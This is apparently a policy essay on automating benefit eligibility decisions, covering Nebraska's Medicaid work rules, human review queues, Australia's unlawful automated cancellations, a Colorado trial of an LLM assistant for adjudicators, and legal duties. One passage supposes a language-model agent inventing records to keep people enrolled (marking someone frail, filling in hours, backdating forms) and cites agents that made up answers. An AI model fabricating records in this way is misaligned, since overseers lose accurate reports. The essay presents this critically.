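In November, state spokesperson Jeff Powell told NPR (*Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, 2026) that the launch had been "very successful". He pointed to state data in KFF's *Early Medicaid Work Requirement Insights From Nebraska* (2026), in which 93% of existing members stayed covered and 86% of applicants subject to the rule either complied or were excluded from it. Another spokesperson told News From The States that staff had managed the new work with "no issues" and that the state had no plans to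 pause.

The state's figures and its critics' figures are compatible. Together they show roughly what happens to 1,000 members at renewal, although the 74% varies from month to month and may not cover exactly the same period as the other figures.

| Outcome | Members, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed from data | 740 |
| Kept coverage after the state asked for information | 190 |
| Lost coverage for not providing information | 64 |
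| Lost coverage for another reason | 6 |

These numbers suggest that Nebraska's default is wrong. Of the roughly 196 people who apparently answered, 190 (97%) kept their coverage. The 64 who did not answer are surely less likely to be eligible, since people who know they don't qualify have little reason to fill in the form. But with the example costs above, closing their cases makes sense only if fewer than 11 of them were eligible, which is under 17%, compared with 97% of those who answered. That could be true, but the state would have to follow up a sample of the 64 to show it.

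The 93% will also look less impressive in 2027, when renewals will happen twice a year. If 93% of members keep their coverage at each renewal, only about 86% will keep it for the whole year.

The result for applicants is less certain, because another 4,434 failed to enrol for "any other reason". Georgetown CCF could not tell whether this group includes people who had trouble with the paperwork. If the 557 recorded refusals are the 14% who did not pass, about 4,000 applicants went through the check. If a tenth of the other 4,434 were also refused because of the work rule, the share who passed would fall from 86% to about 77%.

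Gonshorowski told Tradeoffs that he sees appeals as the "ultimate bellwether" of whether the state got the process right. When the interviewer pointed out that many people who lose coverage never appeal, he said he hoped outreach and staff contact would catch them first. Appeals are the weakest of the usual measures of wrongful closure, and the state's figures on missing information would be a better warning.

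### Who stays silent, and why

Nebraska had sent more than 75,000 letters, 38,000 text messages and 10,000 emails by the end of July, but many people were still confused. A Tradeoffs producer who tested the helpline waited about half an hour and was cut off once. Amy Behnke, who runs the state's association of health centres, described people who filled in the declaration online, received the same form in the post, and didn't know whether to complete it again. An agent could prevent that by checking for a completed declaration before it sends the form.

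Eli McCreary of Omaha learned in June that he had kidney cancer. Then his hospital called to say he no longer had Medicaid and that it would cancel his appointments unless he paid. A call centre told him he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a CT scan and other tests, and Nebraska Appleseed says his care was delayed by over two months. His coverage problem ended only when he turned 65.

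McCreary also has diabetes and a chronic lung disease, and a drug treatment programme had discharged him in March. Under the state's published rules, taking part in drug treatment in any month since his last renewal should have exempted him. His case also shows that the claims search in step 1, run 90 days before renewal, will miss a cancer diagnosed a month later, so the software should repeat the search before it closes a case.

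A better default for members who don't respond would not help people who never apply. Behnke's association usually enrolled about 15 people in Medicaid each month but enrolled none in May, according to PBS's *As states face stricter Medicaid work requirements, Nebraska is an early test*. She believes people assumed they wouldn't qualify or expected the process to overwhelm them, though one organisation's enrolment figures are a small sample.

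### Six months in which silence keeps people covered

On 13 November 2026, CMS announced an optional "hold harmless" grace period for the work requirement. A state that adopts it keeps the same eligibility rules, but through 30 June 2027, when a question about work goes unanswered, the state by default continues the case for a fixed time instead of closing it.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement* explains that, under the reprieve, people who never return the form about work keep their coverage if they are otherwise eligible. This protection applies to applications submitted and renewals started by 30 June. States also avoid penalties for errors in applying the work requirement during the reprieve.

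A programmer could get either condition wrong. Suppose two neighbours have coverage that ends on 31 August 2027. The state starts one renewal on 28 June and the other on 2 July, and neither person answers the question about work. Only the first stays covered. The software therefore has to choose the default by the date each renewal started, rather than change it for everyone on 1 July.

The option also covers only the work requirement. If a woman doesn't return a form that asks about both her work and her income, and the records can't confirm her income, she can still lose coverage. A system that stores a single code for "form not returned" can't distinguish unconfirmed work from unconfirmed income. It would either close cases the state has promised to protect or renew coverage for people whose income nobody has checked.

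By 20 November, three weeks before the deadline for choosing, Casolo had counted four states, including Connecticut and California, that planned to use the option to delay enforcing Medicaid work rules (*4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, 2026).

CMS presents the option as time to improve systems and train staff. It urges states to test how their software handles missing, outdated or conflicting information, and to tell people what the state has already verified and what it still needs. The advocacy group Families USA had made much the same case for a soft launch in Nebraska, arguing in *Nebraska's Rushed Implementation of Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* that a state should run its system for a while before disenrolling anyone.

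Some opponents of the work requirement think the option is too weak. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities wants Congress to repeal the requirement or, failing that, to delay it fully, so that states would send no questions. Under the option, people will still receive letters about work, and many may wrongly assume they have lost their coverage. The Center doubts that states have time to rewrite the letters, so it suggests adding a cover sheet explaining that people can stay covered for now.

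There is also a case for enforcing the rule at once. Supporters say it will move people towards work and save the federal government $325 billion over ten years. During each month of delay, the government pays for coverage that the law would otherwise end. Gonshorowski's reason for starting early was that Nebraska could begin connecting members with job programmes.

Those arguments are stronger if the rule mainly removes people who don't comply. Nebraska's first results suggest that it mostly removes people who don't answer, and job programmes can't help people whom the state has failed to reach. The option is probably worth taking for any state that doesn't yet know how many of the members who don't answer are eligible.

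But the Center's cover sheet may lead fewer people to answer the questions, because it tells them their coverage is safe. The state would then learn less about what will happen in July. A state could write: "You will keep your coverage this time even if you don't reply. Replying now may save you from losing it at your next renewal." It could also send different wordings to random groups and compare the reply rates, since nobody would lose coverage because of the test.

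The default may change again soon. NPR reported that Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, plan to repeal the Medicaid changes in their first 100 hours. The president could veto the bill. An agency should therefore make the default a setting that staff can change and test in a day.

### States that want a medical document at once

A state decides how much proof to demand separately from what to do when no proof arrives, but the two choices interact. Through 2027, federal rules let states accept a person's own statement that she is too ill to work. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) reported in May that 29 of the 43 states subject to the requirement planned to accept such statements for at least some purposes. Nine were undecided and five did not want to accept them.

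By September, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, New Hampshire, North Carolina and Ohio had laws or policies against accepting a person's own statement as proof of medical frailty from the start of 2027, according to *As work requirements kick in for Medicaid* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Jonathan Ingram of the Foundation for Government Accountability, a conservative group that has pressed states to adopt such rules, calls self-attestation "fraud-by-design". People who lie on the form can be charged with perjury, but this is rare.

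Ingram has a point that a signature alone is weak evidence, but so is a missing doctor's letter. Jennifer Tolbert of KFF gave the Associated Press the example of someone who is too ill to work but can't afford a doctor. He applies for Medicaid so that he can see one, and Medicaid asks him for a document from a doctor.

Mistakes also cost more in this group. If losing coverage costs a seriously ill person $10,000 and wrongly covering a healthy one costs $600, closing cases over a missing letter makes sense only when fewer than 6% of the people who fail to send one are seriously ill. Nebraska's declaration allows a cheaper check for false statements. Because each person names a doctor, the state could, with permission, call the doctors of a few hundred people chosen at random, measure how many statements are false, and then decide whether it needs a letter from everyone.

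A state can also require proof but keep covering people who haven't answered. It could start asking for the doctor's letter in January, accept the hold harmless option, and keep people covered while the letters come in. Before anyone lost coverage for lack of a letter, the state would learn how many ill people can't get one.

### Where the law requires closure

The threshold can help legislators and agency managers choose a default, but an automated agent has to follow the law and apply the one they chose. The 2025 statute makes work or a similar activity a condition of eligibility for the people it covers, as CMS explains in its guidance to states. When the hold harmless period ends, or in a state that never adopts it, the case of someone who hasn't replied eventually has to close.

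It can still do a good deal before that day:

1. Run the records check again, including claims and wage reports that have arrived since the first search.
2. Look for unread post, failed uploads and forms filed under another case number.
3. Test every exclusion and exception, and check whether the person belongs in another category of Medicaid.
4. Try another way of reaching her. Her Medicaid insurer may have a newer phone number, and it knows which clinics she uses.
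5. Offer help with the missing proof, and grant any extension the rules allow.
6. Alert staff if the file contains signs that she is eligible, early enough for someone to act before the closing job runs.

Step 3 can make the request unnecessary. Nebraska Appleseed describes a legally blind mother in Lincoln who was wrongly told by a state employee that she would lose Medicaid when her youngest child turned 14. She considered having a medically necessary port removed before that happened. She spent more than an hour on the phone with three staff members before learning that she was in a category exempt from the work requirement, which did not appear on the state's website or in any letter. An agent with access to the case file could have told her this in seconds.

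If every step fails, the agent should close the case on the date the law sets and send a notice that names the missing item, lists what the state has already checked, and explains how to return to the programme or ask for a hearing. The record should read "closed without reply, eligibility not determined" so nobody later mistakes the closure for a finding that she doesn't work.

The agent must not invent a reason to keep someone enrolled. Suppose it finds a diabetes diagnosis in the claims of a man who hasn't replied. Nebraska's criteria also require signs of severity, and he has none on file. The agent can tell a caseworker about the diagnosis and ask the man whether his illness stops him from working. It must not record him as medically frail, fill in 80 hours because he worked that much last year, or backdate a form that arrived late. It also should not draft a declaration with a guessed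 condition for him to sign, because he would sign it under penalty of perjury.

A language-model agent with a general instruction to avoid wrongful closures might do any of these things, just as the consumer agents in Propel's trial made up answers to finish a form. The invented entry could keep one man insured for six months, but it would also remove him from the count of people who lose coverage because of missing paperwork. The officials who chose the default would then have one less reason to change it.

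## Send doubtful cases to a person who can decide them

A caseworker can make judgements that an agent should not, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or whether to accept a neighbour's letter as proof of work. If asking the recipient hasn't settled a case, the next step is usually to refer it to staff. But a referral helps only if the reviewer can reach a different answer from the software's, and reviewers in several benefit systems had little chance of doing so.

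### Which cases to refer

If an agent refers everything, staff won't have time to read anything properly. It can renew the cases that records settle in the person's favour, and send a text about a missing signature. Staff should get the cases in which:

- the law calls for judgement, with words such as "may", "good cause" or "reasonable excuse"
- two records conflict, the difference would change the outcome, and the person's explanation hasn't resolved it
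- nobody has replied, but the file suggests that the person is eligible or was unable to answer, for instance because of a hospital stay
- a document has arrived that the software can't read.

The designer should write these triggers into code, because a language model that refers only the cases it rates as uncertain will not refer those where it is confident and wrong.

### What the reviewer needs to see

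A reviewer who opens a case and finds only "verification incomplete, recommend closure" has to repeat the agent's work or trust it. For the delivery driver in Tulsa, a useful referral might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Missing | Proof of 80 hours' work in any month since his last renewal |
| Already tried | Wage reports on 2 April, a letter on 20 April, texts on 4 and 11 May |
| Apparent conflict | He says he delivers meals for 25 hours a week, but no employer reports wages for him |
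| Received but unusable | Photo of an earnings summary, 14 May, too blurred to read |
| Cover ends | 30 June |
| Reviewer's options | Accept his statement, ask for a new photo, extend the deadline, close |

The entry about the conflict should link to both records and include a note that app work rarely appears in wage reports, so the reviewer can see that the records don't really contradict the applicant. The last row should list only what the rules allow and the software can carry out, because a reviewer can't grant an extension if the screen has no button for it.

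### When a review only confirms the output

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output even when it is wrong. Magesh and colleagues warn that it turns the "humans in the loop" who are meant to catch a model's errors into "mere functionaries". The Dutch student grants officials of the early 1980s are a likely example, since in practice they accepted what the computer proposed.

Even reviewers who distrust the computer can fail to correct it if they have no power to decide differently. In Michigan, logic trees dictated the fraud finding, so a sceptical investigator would have reached the same finding as a credulous one. Training staff to be wary of the computer may reduce automation bias, but it won't help if they can't reach a different decision.

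A high rate of agreement between staff and software can hide either problem. Suppose an agent recommends closing 1,000 cases and is wrong about 50 of them. Staff overrule it 20 times. Even if all 20 of those decisions are correct, 30 of the 50 errors get through. The agency can still truthfully report that a person reviewed every case and agreed with the agent 98% of the time.

The agency can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the queue. It can also hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. This takes longer, so the agency might do it only for a random sample and compare the results with those of ordinary reviews.

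### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

In Australia, officials took part in every one of a set of unlawful benefit cancellations without making the decision that the law required. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss compulsory tasks such as appointments and job searches. Most jobseekers deal with an outside employment services provider, which can record a demerit for each failure. After five demerits and an assessment of whether they can meet their requirements, they may enter a "penalty zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. After the third, their payment is cancelled, and they have to reapply and go four weeks without payment.

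Before imposing a penalty, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law said that the penalty "must" follow if there was no excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an officer who rejected an excuse also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was the right response in the person's circumstances. The notes to the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

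The software stayed the same. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure without an excuse. It had no step for the second question, and officers did not consider it. The Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, found these cancellations unlawful.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had believed that the amendment merely described existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. A tester would have found it by inventing a jobseeker with no valid excuse but a good reason to keep her payment, then looking for a way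 to record the decision to let her keep it.

DEWR had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, but it did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had chosen to pass the risk to jobseekers rather than bear it. The pause was incomplete, and another 45 people later lost their payments automatically under a related provision. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters that warned people of cancellations it had stopped making.

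The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of the people using the employment service. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, that an officer could have weighed under the new discretion.

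DEWR later reviewed the cancellations and decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an officer had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or 68%, at an average of about A$1,440 each. So once someone considered whether to apply the discretion, they usually concluded that the payment should have continued. DEWR's reviewers knew they were correcting an error and may have been more generous than an officer would have been in 2022, but the gap between their decisions and the original cancellations is large.

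The second report also found that officers often had too little information to judge a case well. In the interviews the Ombudsman's staff observed, providers had recorded only minimal, generic background. The outcome depended most on whether jobseekers could argue their own case and were willing to share personal details with an officer they had never dealt with. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that someone was not capable of meeting the requirements rested on newly disclosed information. A homeless person who was too ashamed to tell the officer could therefore lose money if the provider hadn't recorded their homelessness.

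### What Australia did next

In an independent review completed in June 2025, Deloitte could not give assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. According to DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the government funded human decision-makers in December to consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment.

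In August 2026, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, announced in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that the paused powers would return in stages. The power to cancel payments for persistent failures, which caused the 985 unlawful cancellations, will stay paused until the new human decision-making is ready, probably in early 2027.

DEWR confirmed that two other powers returned on 26 October 2026. Services Australia can again suspend payments when people refuse suitable work, and it can cancel a suspended payment if the person doesn't reconnect with employment services or give a valid reason within four weeks. Cancellation is the default for people who don't answer, and this power affects far more people than the one that is still paused. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment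 cancellations*, put the number of cancellations under these rules at more than 80,000 in one year before the pause.

The Antipoverty Centre, which campaigns against the penalties, says they can still happen without human oversight. Duggan had made the restart conditional on system tests, better guidance for decision-makers and extra safeguards. Some of the 80,000 had probably found work and no longer needed the money. An officer could estimate how many by phoning a sample of them before cancelling their payments.

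Parliament had also tried to prevent this kind of error. The 2022 act required the department's secretary to set up a Digital Protections Framework covering matters such as fairness, privacy and accessibility. The department delayed it after the Robodebt inquiry, to keep it consistent with wider government work on automated decisions. It did not consult the public on a draft until September 2026.

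### Colorado's AI assistant for adjudicators

An agent can also help a reviewer prepare a decision without proposing one. Stanford University's RegLab and Colorado's labour department tested this with a tool that drafts follow-up questions about unemployment claims. An adjudicator has to find out why someone left a job, and the worker and employer often disagree. The tool suggests topics to ask about, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator picks some or adds others, and the tool drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit or delete.

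Claimants' data could not leave the state's secure system, so Magesh and colleagues used small models that could run inside it. They trained a version of Meta's LLaMA 3 on 46,000 examples based on the work of experienced adjudicators. The trial used 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four of the eight adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Adjudicators were randomly assigned to start with or without the tool. Six quality reviewers and managers made the blind comparisons.

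All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and half thought it saved time, but the average saving was a negligible four seconds per questionnaire. Easy claims went a little faster, while on hard ones editing used up the time saved. An agency that had relied on its staff's opinions would probably have bought the tool expecting it to save time.

The trial found little automation bias. Adjudicators sent the tool's draft unchanged only 22% of the time and discarded it only 1% of the time. Quality reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to the tool's own. These results are encouraging, but a draft question invites editing more than a recommendation to close a case does, so the trial can't show whether the same adjudicators would have challenged a wrong recommendation.

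The tool may make decisions more consistent. Two adjudicators whose work had been weaker than their colleagues' without it produced markedly better questionnaires with it, and said it often suggested topics they would have missed. A result from two people is weak evidence, but it is a reason to try the tool with new staff first.

The conditions of the trial may have mattered more than the tool. Quality reviewers preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial over those the state had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually good, or may have taken more care because researchers were watching. They also had no backlog, whereas reviewers outside the trial usually have one that limits how long they can spend on each case.

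### The arithmetic of a queue

If an agent refers 10,000 cases and each takes 15 minutes, staff need

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 15}{60} = 2{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases would need about 42 working days. If cover ends in 21 working days, they can finish only about half the cases.

| Minutes per case | Staff hours needed | Cases finished in 21 working days |
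|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | All 10,000 |
| 15 | 2,500 | 5,040 |
| 30 | 5,000 | 2,520 |

A manager could clear the queue by asking reviewers to spend less than eight minutes on each case. The agency could still say that a person had reviewed every closure, but the reviewers would have little time to do more than confirm the agent's recommendation. Sorting the queue by the date cover ends is better than taking cases in order of arrival, but it doesn't give reviewers more time.

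A fraud hold should expire unless staff renew it, but a hold that keeps someone insured should last until a person has decided the case. If that hold expires sooner, the closing job will close the 4,960 cases that nobody has read.

Continuing cover also puts the cost of the delay on the agency, which can shorten it. Suppose cover costs $300 a month and half of the people waiting are ineligible. Another month of cover for the 4,960 unread cases would waste about $744,000. Reviewing them would take 1,240 hours, or about $50,000 at $40 an hour, so the agency would have a strong reason to hire more reviewers. If it stopped the cover instead, the people waiting would bear the cost and the agency would appear to save money.

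If the law fixes a closing date and allows no extension, the agency has to refer cases earlier or spread out its renewals. With a queue of 42 working days, a case referred a month before cover ends will not be decided in time.

### What US law requires

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The state must give timely notice with detailed reasons. Recipients can present their case in person and question witnesses against them, and an impartial official must base the decision on the evidence and explain it. The court reasoned that someone without the means to live can't wait for a later hearing to correct an error.

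*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the requirement more flexible. The court allowed the government to stop disability insurance payments before a full hearing, partly because eligibility doesn't depend on financial need and is decided largely on medical records. It set out a test that weighs the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of wrongly losing it under the current procedure, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

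Numbers can inform the test, although it is not a formula. A 15-minute review at $40 an hour costs $10. If a wrongful closure costs $3,000, review pays for itself when it prevents one wrongful closure in every 300 cases reviewed. An agency can't make that comparison without knowing how often its agent is wrong. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that adopting AI without evaluating it is therefore likely to violate due process. This is not settled law, but it gives an agency a legal reason to keep the results of its evaluations.

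Many agencies handle cases poorly even without AI. Ho and colleagues cite federal figures showing that nearly half of states' SNAP denials in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. An agent trained to imitate past decisions would learn from these faulty denials too.

Benefits can also continue during an appeal. Medicaid must generally send notice at least ten days before it ends coverage. If the person asks for a hearing before the closing date, coverage usually continues until the decision, although the state may try to recover the cost if the person loses. The closing job therefore has to check for hearing requests, including any in unread post. SNAP benefits continue only until the certification period ends, so someone who loses SNAP because of a missed recertification interview can appeal but usually has no benefit left to continue.

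### Who may make the decision

Merit-staffing rules require states to use civil servants, hired for their qualifications and protected from political pressure, for some eligibility work. In SNAP, these staff must conduct the interviews and decide eligibility. Medicaid agencies may delegate eligibility decisions only to government bodies with merit-based staffing. The rules date from the New Deal of the 1930s and were meant to keep politicians from giving or withholding aid as a favour.

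Federal rules on who must make determinations are hard to apply to software. Ho and colleagues describe a conflict between regulations that require merit staff to make the determinations and others that require states to outsource the technology. During a surge in claims, a state may have to choose between missing its deadlines and automating work that the rules reserve for merit staff. One agency claimed that its AI had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Whether merit staff decided those claims depends on what they did before each decision became final.

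The rules don't guarantee a real review either, because a civil servant who approves a closure every 30 seconds may satisfy the staffing rule. New Mexico's promise that caseworkers make the decisions would be more reassuring if the state published how often they overrule the software.

### The EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, AI systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing the duties for these systems took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

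Once the duties apply, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under the act, they should also watch for automation bias. Authorities must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a reviewer who can only click "confirm" would not be enough. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

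The act has important gaps. A tool that performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares a case for human assessment can fall outside the high-risk class, unless it profiles people. A vendor could describe a payslip reader that way, although a misread payslip can cause someone to lose a benefit. The act's introductory text also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The act might therefore not have covered Australia's automatic cancellations at all, though the EU's data protection law separately restricts decisions made entirely by automated means.

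Older systems may have more time. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply for high-risk systems already in use, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendments clarify which systems qualify for this grace period. An agency that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties apply, so it would be sensible to include those duties in the contract.

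### Why appeals repair little

Appeals correct few errors when few people appeal. In the earlier example, eight successful appeals corrected about 2% of 345 wrongful closures. If all ten people who appealed had won, the figure would still have been only about 3%. Better hearings matter to the people who get one, but about 97% of the wrongful closures never had a hearing.

As in Michigan, the problem that made someone lose the benefit, such as an unread notice, can also stop them from appealing. After DEWR reviewed its unlawful cancellations, it refused compensation to 313 people and offered them a chance to send more information. By December 2025, 54 of them (about 17%) had done so. Some of the rest may have had no loss to report, but DEWR was asking people to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier. The Ombudsman thought this was unfair because the agencies had made the error.

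Appeals can also be too slow to help. *An Australian’s Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes one man's case. Services Australia approved his unemployment benefit in July 2025, then cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed to a job plan in time. The tribunal decided his appeal almost a year later, in July 2026.

Australia's larger compensation scheme still depends on people claiming. In October 2026 the government began inviting more than 50,000 people to do so (Cedar News, *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions*, 2026). Claims let people describe losses that no database contains, such as a loan to pay the rent, but those who ignore the letter will probably get nothing. In the earlier scheme, DEWR recommended payments from its own records without waiting for a claim. A government could pay the lost benefit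 automatically where its records show the loss, and also invite claims for anything more.

An agency can make a successful appeal help more people by searching for the same error in other cases. Suppose a hearing officer finds that the software closed a woman's case while her payslip was waiting in the upload queue. The agency could then find every case the software closed with an unread upload, restore the benefits and read the documents. One appeal might lead the agency to correct hundreds of closures, including those of people who never opened the notice.

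## Watch for the pressures that favour denial

An agency may set its system to close incomplete cases by default, even though few caseworkers would choose to close a woman's case while her payslip is waiting in the upload queue. The agency may do this because it can lose money over the errors that federal auditors count, and closing an eligible person's case is usually not one of them. A vendor's contract or a sudden rise in claims can also lead an agency to choose this default.

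### The errors that cost a state money

From 2029, states whose Medicaid eligibility errors exceed 3% face financial penalties. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, and the doctoral student Himaja Nagireddy point out that the 3% counts only errors that keep ineligible people enrolled. In a 2026 article, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout*, they argue that this pushes states to enforce the work requirement strictly.

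Missing documents make the imbalance worse. Under the 2025 law that created the work requirement, a payment can also count as an error when the file has too little information to confirm eligibility. An open case with a missing payslip can therefore count against the state even if the person qualifies, and closing the case removes that risk.

SNAP's measure is somewhat more balanced because its payment error rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state gains nothing by paying households too little. In fiscal year 2024 the national rate was 10.9%, and overpayments made up 9.3 percentage points of it. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of benefits, but under the 2025 law most states with high error rates will pay a share from October 2027.

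| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that pays out $1 billion a year would save $50 million by reducing its error rate from 10.1% to 9.9%. States are already under pressure because the formula uses error rates from earlier years. Since October 2026, they have also paid 75% of SNAP's administrative costs, up from 50%, so hiring caseworkers to check files more carefully costs them more.

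Wrongly refusing a household doesn't affect a state's payment error rate, because auditors calculate it from households that receive benefits. A separate measure, the case and procedural error rate, covers refusals, closures and suspensions. The finding that nearly half of denials in 2023 were faulty comes from this measure, but the cost-sharing formula doesn't use it. If an office overpays a self-employed cleaner by $80, the state's payment error rate rises, but it doesn't change if the office refuses her over a missing receipt.

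Software will take on some of this work. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Florida lawmakers included an AI system for checking SNAP eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. The people who configure such a system will need to know which errors it should avoid, and the payment error rate is the obvious target to give them.

### How the penalty moves a cut-off

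In a hypothetical example, a model scores 10,000 Medicaid renewals from 0 to 100 by how likely each person is to be eligible. The agency renews everyone at or above a cut-off and closes the other cases.

| Score | Eligible people | Ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 6,930 | 70 |
| 70–89 | 1,380 | 120 |
| 50–69 | 600 | 200 |
| 30–49 | 200 | 200 |
| 0–29 | 60 | 240 |

The next table shows the result of each possible cut-off. The last column uses the costs from the earlier rule for closing silent cases: $600 for wrongly keeping someone and $3,000 for wrongly closing a case.

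| Cut-off | Ineligible share of those kept | Eligible people who lose coverage | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 0 | $0.50 million |
| 30 | 6.1% | 60 | $0.53 million |
| 50 | 4.2% | 260 | $1.01 million |
| 70 | 2.2% | 860 | $2.69 million |
| 90 | 1.0% | 2,240 | $6.76 million |

If the agency looks only at the 3% limit, it will choose a cut-off of 70. That removes 640 ineligible people and 860 eligible ones, and costs more than five times as much as having no cut-off. This can happen without anyone in the agency wanting eligible people to lose coverage, because a programmer told to "get errors below 3%" will arrive at 70 in a few minutes.

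Staff could instead review the 1,200 people who score between 30 and 69. If they decided every case correctly, the error rate would be 2.0%, well within the limit, and only 60 eligible people would lose coverage. At 15 minutes a case and $40 an hour, the reviews would cost the agency $12,000, while automatic closures would cost it almost nothing. The reviews would save coverage for 800 eligible people, but the agency would get no credit for that under the penalty.

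The real rules are less crude. Federal error rates are based on dollars instead of people, and a Medicaid agency must ask the person for information before closing a case based on data. But an agency could still use a score to decide who gets a request for documents, and some eligible people won't answer it.

### Who should choose the cut-off

Mello and Nagireddy argue that models should minimise the risk of wrongful disenrolment, and that state programmes rather than vendors should set the cut-offs and decide when uncertain cases go to staff. They would also limit AI to tasks it does well, such as extracting facts from a payslip, and consider it riskier to have AI judge whether someone is medically frail.

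The proposal leaves a value judgement to officials who answer to voters and courts, but the state also pays the penalty. An official looking at the table above might therefore have more reason to choose 70 than a vendor on a flat fee would. So the proposal also needs to show how many eligible people lose coverage at each cut-off, beside the error rate. The monthly dashboards that Stanford Health Policy describes would partly meet this need, since they would track appeals and procedural disenrolments as well as errors.

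Supporters of strict checks have a good argument for penalising states in some way. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of covering adults in the Medicaid expansion. If an ineligible man's coverage costs $300 a month, the state saves only $30 a month by ending it, which may be less than the cost of investigating him. Without a penalty, a state would have little financial reason to investigate. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in who receives the money, and public support for a programme may suffer if people believe nobody checks.

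But the same reasoning applies to wrongful closures, which cost the state little and the person a great deal. Auditors already measure them in SNAP, so Congress could keep the 3% limit and add a penalty for closing eligible people's cases. Until it does, an agency can at least hold its own managers to both figures.

### What a vendor's contract rewards

Federal funding favours software over staff. According to CBPP's *Assessing the Medicaid Work Requirement Vendor Landscape*, the federal government pays 90% of the cost of designing and building Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of the cost of running them, including most eligibility worker costs. A dollar of state money buys $10 of new software but $4 of a caseworker's time. A state with a backlog may therefore buy more software when it needs more people to read documents.

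Someone must also pay to update the system when the rules change, as they did in October when a court altered the test for medical frailty. If the contract treats every correction as new work, the state has to negotiate a price while the system keeps closing cases under the old rule. A better contract would set a deadline and a price for updates that follow a change in the law, and require the vendor to fix its own mistakes for free.

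Who applies the rules matters just as much. Some vendors' products send the state the facts, such as a person's income, and the state's own system applies the work requirement. Others apply the requirement and send only "compliant" or "non-compliant". CBPP notes that the second arrangement may mean less work for the state. It may also leave the state unable to tell whether a person failed because she worked only 60 hours or because the software treated a blank as zero.

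The state can avoid that by owning the rules. Nava, a technology company, publishes the code for its work-requirement tool. A state can run the tool without paying Nava, or hire Nava and own the finished product. Outsiders can see very little of the largest system builders' products, which is largely why CBPP left those products out of its review. CBPP warns that relying on a single vendor for most of the work can raise costs and make the vendor harder to hold to account.

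The way a state pays its vendor also affects what the vendor has reason to improve.

| Product | Price | What brings in more money |
|---|---|---|
| DiCIT, which collects income data with consent | About $3 per successful verification | More people completing the process |
| The Work Number, a payroll database | About $15 per report | More reports |
| MedicaidKeeper, which records activities and exemptions | $1 per enrollee per year | More enrollees |
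| Income Passport, which collects income data with consent | Flat annual subscription | Nothing, until renewal of the contract |

None of these prices rewards closing a case. DiCIT's comes closest to what a designer would want, because a person who gives up halfway brings in no fee. A fee per application needs more care, since someone who wrongly loses coverage and applies again could generate a second fee. A state could also hold back part of any fee until a follow-up sample shows how many closed cases belonged to eligible people.

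### Medicare pays vendors to refuse

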